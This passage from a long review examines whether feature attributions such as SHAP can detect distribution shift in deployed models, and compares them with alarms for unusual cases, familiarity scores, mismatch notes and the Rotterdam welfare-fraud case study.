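| Predictions, by distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of features by attribution | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
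| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Explanation shift was the only measure to reach 0.98 in all three columns. But the distance between the distributions of predictions did almost as well, and a bank could compute it without SHAP values. The low score of 0.18 for a classifier on the inputs may be due more to the type of classifier than to the inputs. A logistic regression, the kind of detector Mougan used on the attributions, cannot detect a new correlation in raw inputs whose averages stay the same, but a more flexible classifier could. Even a measure that rises steadily with the shift could raise many false alarms in use.

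The result also depends on the version of SHAP. Marginal SHAP values for a linear model ignore correlations, so in the model f = x₁ + x₂ a new correlation between x₁ and x₂ does not change the distribution of either attribution. Mougan and colleagues use conditional Shapley values to show that a linear model's attributions respond to a new correlation. But conditional values can be nonzero for a feature the model ignores, so the harmless change in x₃ could set off an alarm if x₃ is correlated with x₁.

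Other experiments in the thesis support the claim that the method measures a shift's effect on the model. When a new group appeared in the data, the attributions of more complex models changed, but those of decision trees with only one or two levels hardly did. A test on the inputs would give the same result for every model. LIME explanations worked about as well as SHAP values, but they took much longer to compute and could be unstable.

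Mougan and colleagues also trained models on census data from California in 2014 and applied them to data from across the United States in 2018. California had changed the least. For a model that predicts income, the thesis reports the largest shift in Puerto Rico, mainly because of people's place of birth. For a model that predicts long commutes, the 2023 paper reports the largest shift in Puerto Rico, but the thesis reports it in Kansas. The method therefore seems better at showing that a model is being used on a different population than at ranking populations by how much they differ.

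### Why one chart is not enough

Suppose x₁ takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often in the reference data. Its attributions range from −2 to +2. If x₁ rises by 1 in every new case, the attributions range from −1 to +3. A chart that shows an attribution of +2 for x₁ could come from either set.

Suppose someone sees one random chart from each set and has to say which is new. If they pick the one with the higher score for x₁, and toss a coin when the scores are equal, they will be right 68% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.68. With a thousand charts from each set, it would be easy to see that the average score for x₁ has risen from 0 to 1.

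The differences between individual cases can be even smaller in real data. In one of the census experiments, half of the new cases came from a group that was missing from the training data. Mougan tried six kinds of detector on seven kinds of model, and the AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.625. The highest possible value was about 0.75, because the other half of the new cases came from the familiar population. Even a classifier trained on both sets of attributions could barely tell which individual explanations were new, and a loan officer has neither set to compare against.

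A single case is sometimes enough to detect a shift, if the reference attributions are available. At Bank B, every past applicant with a loan score of −0.3 had an income score of −0.05. The new applicant's scores are −0.3 and +0.05, a pair that no past applicant had. Software with access to the past charts could flag her, although both scores look ordinary on her own chart. It could also flag her from her loans and income, without any attributions.

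Cardozo and colleagues likewise needed heat maps from many models to train a classifier that found information people could not see.

### Alarms based on rankings

Some companies already sell software that monitors attributions. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a service that compares the order of the features by attribution in the training data with their order in recent data. It uses a score called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain):

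NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ is the feature in position i in the training data, f′ᵢ is the feature in that position in the recent data, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the order has not changed, and the service raises an alert if the score falls below 0.9.

Suppose loans, income and age had attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in training. The service raises an alert if loans and income swap places, which lowers the score to 0.87, but not if income and age swap places, which lowers it only to 0.97. The formula is designed to give more weight to the features that mattered most in training.

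However, a ranking leaves out most of the information in the attributions. If every attribution doubled, the order would stay the same and the score would be 1. This probably explains why rankings did so much worse than the full set of attributions in Mougan's comparison. Nigenda and colleagues argue that a change in attributions can be an early sign of lower accuracy, but their case study tests the service's bias alarm, not its attribution alarm.

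Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, show that a ranking of features by importance can fail to reveal a shift. They added random noise to test data and used a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models to compare the models' most important features before and after. On one artificial dataset, a model's AUC for its own task fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but its top five features stayed in the same order.

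They also altered age and race in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the privileged group. The SHAP rankings stayed largely stable, and age was not among the top five features before or after the change.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a list of top features, but weaker evidence against explanation shift, because Zafar and colleagues did not compare the full distributions of attributions. They propose combining SHAP with other monitors and doing an audit if any of them detects a change. At least one monitor detected a change in every test, including some in which the model's performance hardly changed, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test for false alarms.

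### Can the alarm come before the errors?

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the model starts to fail. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests whether attributions can give such early warning for models that classify graphs, which are networks such as bank accounts linked by payments. The attributions score the links. The models produce prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. The paper counts a model as failing when its sets fall short of that rate.

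They argue that early warning is possible if the model has a fallback. For example, a model might be able to detect fraud from either of two patterns of payments. If the first pattern slowly disappears, the predictions stay correct because the second remains, but the attributions move from the first pattern to the second. The model fails only when the second pattern disappears as well.

In simulations of four kinds of gradual change, a monitor that combined two measures of attributions gave a warning 8 to 14.5 steps before the model failed. It raised no alarm after a harmless change. The early warning depended on the model having a second pattern to fall back on when the first disappeared. Some models could not manage without the first pattern, and for these the alarm typically came after the failure. When both patterns disappeared at once, there was no time for a warning.

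The main measure tracks how much attribution the originally important links keep. It missed one harmful change, an increase in the number of background links, raising no alarm in any of the 30 runs even though the prediction sets failed in all of them. The second measure, which tracks how the attribution is spread over different types of link, detected the change, as did tests that used only the structure of the graphs. The structural tests gave warnings about as early as the attributions did, but they raised false alarms on real transaction data that had not shifted, where the main attribution measure raised none.

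In another test, the main measure detected an artificial gradual shift added to the real data 27 steps before the failure. But none of the methods that work without correct answers gave advance warning of a real market's sudden shutdown.

### Unusual gradients in a single input

Some methods do raise an alarm about a single input, but they analyse gradients inside the network instead of showing a person a heat map. *GAIA* (2023) uses the derivatives of the class score with respect to a network's internal features. For familiar pictures, many of these derivatives are exactly zero. For unfamiliar pictures, far fewer are. One version of the method calculates the share dₖ of non-zero derivatives in each internal feature map k and combines them:

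score = √(Σ dₖ²)

A high score marks the picture as unfamiliar. The researchers suggest that a network gives some importance to almost everything in a picture it doesn't recognise.

They tested this version on a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, this version also accepted 3.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 26.4% for the best of the other methods. With another network design, it accepted 18.0% of unfamiliar pictures. On a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a different version of GAIA accepted 37.4%, while a method that does not use gradients accepted 32.2%. GAIA also performs worse on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

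These results are compatible with the audit by Denain and Steinhardt, in which attributions often failed to flag pictures from a class missing from the training data. GAIA uses numbers from inside the network that no heat map displays, and most of its unfamiliar pictures came from quite different collections, such as house numbers and textures.

GAIA can calculate a score without training data, but choosing the cut-off requires running familiar pictures through the network. Without them, the user would not know what a normal score is, or whether a large gradient is a bad sign. According to *GradPCA* (2025), some researchers found larger and more erratic gradients on unfamiliar inputs, while another method, GradNorm, measures a different gradient that is usually stronger on familiar ones. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) goes beyond detection and uses gradients to find the internal features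 that make a network falsely confident, then suppresses them as the network runs.

### When the correct answer changes

Explanation shift cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the bank's applicants in 2021 resembled those in 2020, its program would produce the same attributions as before, and the detector's AUC would stay near 0.5. More people with four or five loans might have applied because of the new loan limit, which would shift the attributions. But the bank could not tell from the alarm that the program's limit was out of date.

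For the same reason, a bank cannot use the method to measure how much accuracy its model has lost. Mougan and colleagues state that predicting a loss of performance without correct answers requires further assumptions, for example that no concept shift has occurred. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, similarly states that a change in a model's predictions can be detected without correct answers but does not prove that the model has become less accurate.

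Once correct answers are available, attributions can help locate a concept shift. One way is to train a second model on the new answers and compare its attributions with those of the first. In an experiment in Mougan's thesis, the correct answer changed from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂². Tests could not distinguish the old inputs, answers or predictions from the new ones, but the two models' SHAP values clearly differed.

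The other way is to explain the model's errors instead of its outputs. Lundberg and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, applied SHAP to the loss, a measure of how far each prediction is from the correct answer. A feature then gets a negative value if it made the prediction more accurate and a positive value if it made the prediction less accurate. They tested this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, using about 147,000 procedures from four years. They trained the model on the first year and used the other three to simulate the model in use.

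First, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the value for room 6 changed from negative to positive when the swap began. A monitor that only counts how often each room appears would also miss such a swap if the hospital used both rooms equally often.

The method then revealed two problems that the researchers had not known about. One was a temporary fault in the hospital's records system, which had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. The other was a concept shift, in which a feature that marked a treatment for irregular heartbeat at first made the predictions more accurate but over time made them worse. The researchers learned from the hospital that new catheters and changes in staffing had made the treatment faster.

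Explanation shift misses this kind of change. Lundberg and colleagues found it because they had the true durations, which a hospital knows as soon as each procedure ends. The bank would find it harder to learn that rejecting Ahmed was a mistake, because an applicant who is refused a loan cannot show that he would have repaid it. To find out, somebody would have to review a sample of rejections under the current rules.

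## What warns people better than an attribution?

A bank can learn that its program has gone wrong by reviewing past rejections, but Nadia has to decide about one applicant now. Her software could warn her more directly than a SHAP chart does by flagging unusual applications, scoring how similar each one is to the model's training data, or noting where the bank already knows the program no longer fits its setting.

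### Alarms for unusual cases

In *Warnings and Endorsements* (2024), DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested alarms on people who received an AI algorithm's predictions and could adjust them. *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* had accepted the paper by the end of July 2025, according to DiSorbo's CV. Some cases were inliers, which resemble the training data, and others were outliers, which do not. An algorithm that does well on inliers may err on outliers because it has to extrapolate, so people should make larger adjustments to its predictions for outliers.

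The researchers suspected that people adjust an algorithm's predictions by too similar an amount for ordinary and unusual cases. Suppose the predictions are 10 too low for ordinary cases and 50 too low for unusual ones. Someone who sees only one kind of case can learn to add the right amount. Someone who sees a mixture may add 30 every time, which is too much for the ordinary cases and too little for the unusual ones.

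As suspected, people in the first experiment who faced both inliers and outliers deviated 143% to 176% more from the best possible prediction than people who faced only one kind. Their main difficulty was therefore recognising when the algorithm needed more correction, rather than correcting it.

In a second experiment, participants received a warning when a case's feature values were outliers and an endorsement when they were inliers. Warnings reduced the average deviation by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. In the invented example, cutting the deviation by about half would mean adding 20 to the ordinary predictions and 40 to the unusual ones, so each is off by 10 instead of 20.

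In the first experiment, people who faced a mixture of cases deviated 2.43 to 2.76 times as much as people who faced one kind. A 49% cut would reduce that to 1.24 to 1.41 times as much. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from two experiments, but it suggests that the messages removed most of the extra error. A third experiment showed that the messages also work for "fringeliers", the researchers' term for cases with values just outside the range of the training data.

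The apartment price experiments also suggest that warnings help. People who saw the model's formula stopped making larger errors on the strangest apartments when a message pointed out the odd layout. But DiSorbo and colleagues measured what the messages added, not whether they worked better than an attribution. We can expect them to work better because an alarm uses information that an attribution lacks.

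### How an alarm can tell Bank A from Bank B

The simplest alarm goes off when a value lies outside the range of the training data. It would catch an applicant who had 12 loans or was 150 years old, whether or not the program uses age. It would miss the applicant with 3 loans and an income of 55 who was new to Bank B, because each of her values is ordinary on its own.

To catch her, the alarm has to consider the features together. The reference list of *Warnings and Endorsements* includes an article on one way to do this, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average, given how much the features usually vary and whether they rise and fall together. With two features, its square is

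D² = (V₂a² − 2Cab + V₁b²) / (V₁V₂ − C²)

where a and b are the case's differences from the average loans and the average income, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of loans and income, and C is their covariance, which is negative if one tends to fall when the other rises.

The applicant has 1.5 more loans than average and an income 5 above average. At Bank A, loans and income are unrelated, so C is 0. At Bank B, people with more loans have lower incomes, and C is −5.

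| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| D² for every past applicant | 2 | 2 |
| D² for the new applicant | 2 | 26 |
| Her attributions | −0.3 and +0.05 | −0.3 and +0.05 |

Bank B's software could easily flag her without the loan formula, because the distance depends only on the applicants' features and the bank's records.

This is also the alarm's weakness, because the distance doesn't measure how the program uses the features or whether its answer is right. If the program ignores age, an alarm set off by the impossible age is a false alarm.

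Whether an alarm would have helped Ahmed depends on the records. If the bank had trained its program only on loans it granted under the old limit, nobody in the data would have had a fourth loan. An alarm for Ahmed's application might then have led Nadia to ask for a manual review. If the records also included rejected applicants with four loans, his application would have looked ordinary.

Even if the alarm had worked, Nadia would not have learned about the new regulation from it. The same alarm would have gone off for an applicant with four loans in 2020, when rejecting him was correct. If the limit had fallen from three loans to two, the program would have kept approving applicants with three loans, who look like many earlier customers. An endorsement could do harm here by marking the case as ordinary, which would encourage Nadia to accept a wrong approval.

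### A familiarity score beside a saliency map

A score can show how familiar a case is, while an alarm only marks it as ordinary or unusual. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed such a score next to a saliency map to 418 people chosen to represent the British population.

Participants looked at photographs of skin lesions. A neural network had assessed whether each lesion was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The display had four parts:

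- the photograph
- a melanoma score from 0 to 100
- a reliability score from 0 to 100, which indicates how well the photograph matches what the network was trained on
- a saliency map, which the researchers computed with Integrated Gradients and displayed with an outline of the lesion drawn by experts.

The software calculates the reliability score by comparing the network's internal features for the photograph with those of the nearest training images. It does this at several layers and measures how consistent the results are. A low score means people should be careful with the prediction, even if the melanoma score looks decisive.

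In one case, the melanoma score was 98 and the saliency map overlapped 90% with the experts' outline, but the reliability score was only 11. Without the reliability score, the display would have suggested that the network was confident and using the right part of the image. In cases like this, an attribution gives false reassurance that a familiarity score could correct.

Each participant judged 15 photographs, and the researchers made sure every set included cases with conflicting signals. They did not analyse separately how people reacted to those conflicts, but they list this as a question for further work. They have published the data, so others could do the analysis without running a new experiment.

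Ventura and colleagues mainly tested what people should learn about the network before they use it. They divided participants into five groups:

| Group | What participants saw beforehand |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
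| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction |

For each photograph, participants rated their trust in the prediction from 0 to 100. The limitations group averaged about 73 and the low-information group about 67, so people who had learned about the network's weaknesses trusted its predictions more. The full-disclosure group received everything the limitations group did except the demonstration. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of either group, so the experiment does not establish that the demonstration raised trust.

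More trust can be an improvement if people trusted the network too little before, so the researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the network's performance, such as its accuracy on the photographs each person had seen. For three of the six measures, the gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the limitations and low-information groups. On average, the instructions accounted for about 3% of the variation in this gap, while the set of photographs accounted for about 31%.

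The researchers take the larger figure as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but part of it would arise even if people noticed nothing. Someone who rates every prediction 70 is off by 5 points if the network is right 75% of the time and by 20 points if it is right 50% of the time. The set of photographs explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

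The participants' trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is not surprising because they did not see the true diagnoses. A person who checks a mole with an app at home may never learn the true diagnosis either.

Everyone in the skin-lesion study saw both the saliency map and the reliability score, so the results don't show how each one affected trust. The photographs also came from the ordinary test set, which was part of the original collection but kept out of training. A reliability score of 11 therefore marked an unusual picture in that collection, not one from a new clinic or camera. To test the score as a warning of distribution shift, researchers would need photographs from a new source and a group that saw only the saliency map.

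The score also depends on what the network represents internally. It could fail on a skin disease that shares the features of an ordinary mole, like the detector that hardly recognised dogs as unfamiliar. If doctors changed the definition of melanoma, the scores for existing photographs would stay the same.

### Notes about known mismatches

Alarms and familiarity scores cannot detect a change that does not affect the inputs, but a person can, and the software can pass on what that person knows. Seamful XAI, the design method for which Ehsan and colleagues invented the story of Ahmed and Nadia, is based on this idea.

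The method adapts an idea from earlier research on computers in everyday settings. Designers usually try to make technology seamless, so that users don't have to think about how it works. A seamful design shows some imperfections so that users can respond to them. The standard example is a map of Wi-Fi strength in a room, which lets people avoid spots with a weak signal.

Seamful XAI applies this to AI in three stages. Developers and users should go through them together, if possible before the system is in use.

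1. They imagine a breakdown, such as the program rejecting one of the bank's best customers.
2. They look for the seams that could cause it. They ask what they would have to do to make the breakdown happen, at what point in the system's life the cause could arise, and how reality might differ from what the developers expect. In Ahmed's case, they would only have to leave the program alone after the regulations changed. The expectation is that the program applies the current limit, but in reality it applies the limit from its last update.
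3. They decide which seams to show to users and which to hide. Every seam they show should serve a purpose, such as helping Nadia to contest a decision.

Nadia's chart addresses only what Ehsan and colleagues call the "why" question. The "why not" question is why the program didn't account for the new limit, and the answer is that program updates lag behind policy changes. The bank could have told Nadia about this lag in 2020, before anyone knew which rule would change next.

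A general note of this kind would apply to every application, so it would not single out Ahmed's. A more specific note could appear only when the old and new rules give different results. With limits of three and five, it would appear only for applicants with four or five loans. A bank that can write this check can usually also correct the program, so the note would be most useful before the bank does so. Other mismatches are harder to correct. The South Asian cancer clinics that give higher doses because of power cuts would need a treatment-planning model trained on different data, but a note could warn their doctors immediately.

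In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) propose a related kind of note that describes how an AI system performs on particular subgroups of cases. For example, a note could have given the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' pretrial model separately for defendants under 25 and for older ones, which participants could not learn by moving the age slider.

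The different warnings would detect different problems at the banks:

| Situation | SHAP chart | Alarm for unusual cases | Note about a known mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant has 12 loans | A very large score | Yes | Only if somebody expected it |
| Three loans and an income of 55 at Bank B | No sign | Yes, if it considers the features together | Only if somebody expected it |
| The limit rises to five, and nobody in the records has four loans | No sign | Yes, but without the reason | Yes |
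| The limit rises to five, and the records include people with four loans | No sign | No | Yes |
| The limit falls to two, and an applicant has three loans | No sign | No | Yes |

The "yes" in the last column applies only if somebody noticed the new regulation and wrote the note. A note works only for mismatches that somebody has found, so the bank would also need an alarm for cases that nobody foresaw.

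Ehsan and colleagues tested their method with 43 AI practitioners and users, who worked through scenarios based on real uses of AI. They found that it helped participants foresee harms, find the seams behind them, identify where in the system's lifecycle those seams arise, and think of ways to use them. A team at the bank could therefore plausibly have anticipated the problem with the loan limit. But a design exercise cannot show whether loan officers who see the resulting notes catch more wrong rejections, or whether they stop reading the notes after a month. It also cannot show how many seams the participants missed, because there is no complete list to check theirs against.

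### Practice at finding errors

*To Err Is AI!* reports a test of whether training people to be more critical makes specific warnings unnecessary. In the study, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, participants first decided alone. They then saw the AI system's advice, with LIME highlighting the ten words that most influenced it, and decided again. The advice was right for eight of every ten reviews.

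Between two batches of ten reviews, 177 of the participants practised "debugging" on eight more. For each review, they corrected any misleading highlights, said whether the advice was right, and then learned whether they had been correct. The researchers had chosen the eight reviews so that the advice was wrong for half of them and the highlights were unhelpful for half. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

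The researchers hoped that people would learn when to believe the system. Instead, the figures for those who practised fell slightly:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first decision | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a correct first decision despite wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

Practice did not teach people to tell good advice from bad. Afterwards, they accepted good advice less often and were no better at resisting bad advice (second and third rows). The practice may not have caused the decline, because the change did not differ significantly between the groups, including the group without feedback. The researchers suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have made people underestimate it. On average, participants thought the advice was right for about six reviews in ten, both before and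 after the practice.

This resembles the problem in the prediction experiments by DiSorbo and colleagues, where people needed help to tell the cases apart. People can know that a system sometimes fails without knowing when it is failing. If they respond by distrusting all its advice, they lose accuracy when the system is better than they are, as it was here. Relying on the advice less would be sensible if a distribution shift really did make it wrong half of the time. The study did not test this, because all the reviews came from the same dataset.

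### Hazards outside the model

The loan limit became outdated because of how the bank organised its work, not because of anything the program calculated. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of the hazards in a real system arise this way. The system is a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud.

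Dutch municipalities must regularly re-examine people who receive long-term social assistance. Rotterdam used a model with 315 features to choose whom to investigate. The model accounted for 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city stopped using it in 2021. Journalists later found that it selected people from vulnerable groups, such as migrants and single mothers, more often than expected. The likely reason is that the training data didn't match the population on which the city used the model. Some of the data came from investigations of people whom experts had picked, so some groups may have been overrepresented.

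An alarm for unusual cases would not have exposed this bias, because members of an overrepresented group resemble the training data especially closely. The alarm might also have gone off too often to be useful. If each of 315 features had a 1% chance of lying outside the training range, independently of the others, about 96% of people would set it off on at least one feature.

Buszydlik and colleagues used a method from safety engineering. They mapped which teams and software controlled the decisions, then looked for ways a necessary action might be missing, badly timed or unsafe. They identified five hazards and asked whether explanations could reduce each one, assuming the explanations were faithful and meaningful.

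| Hazard | Could explanations reduce it? |
|---|---|
| The data are poor or biased | Not enough, though they may make officials think about the data |
| Staff misinterpret the model's results | Yes |
| People don't learn that a model selected them | No |
| People complain late or not at all | Yes, by showing what they could contest or change |
| The model selects people again after an investigation has cleared them | No |

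The researchers conclude that explanations could reasonably mitigate only two of the five hazards. A simpler model would not have solved the problem, because even a weighted sum is hard to follow with 315 features. Some of the suggestions they generated for how a person could get a different result required changing as many as 70 features.

The count of two out of five does not measure how much harm explanations could prevent, because the hazards may not be equally likely or serious. Buszydlik and colleagues worked from public documents and reasoned about what could have happened, and they say other systems would need their own analyses. But their argument does not depend on the exact count, because a description of how the model computed a score cannot remove a hazard that arises before the model receives its data or after it produces the score.

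The researchers suggest a simple solution to the repeated investigations. Rotterdam's staff already filtered the model's selections, and they could have checked then how often the city had investigated each person. This check requires no insight into the model, but someone has to be responsible for it. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had found that the department did not clearly assign responsibility for the whole system. A note about the loan limit would likewise depend on someone at the bank whose job is to compare the program with each new regulation.
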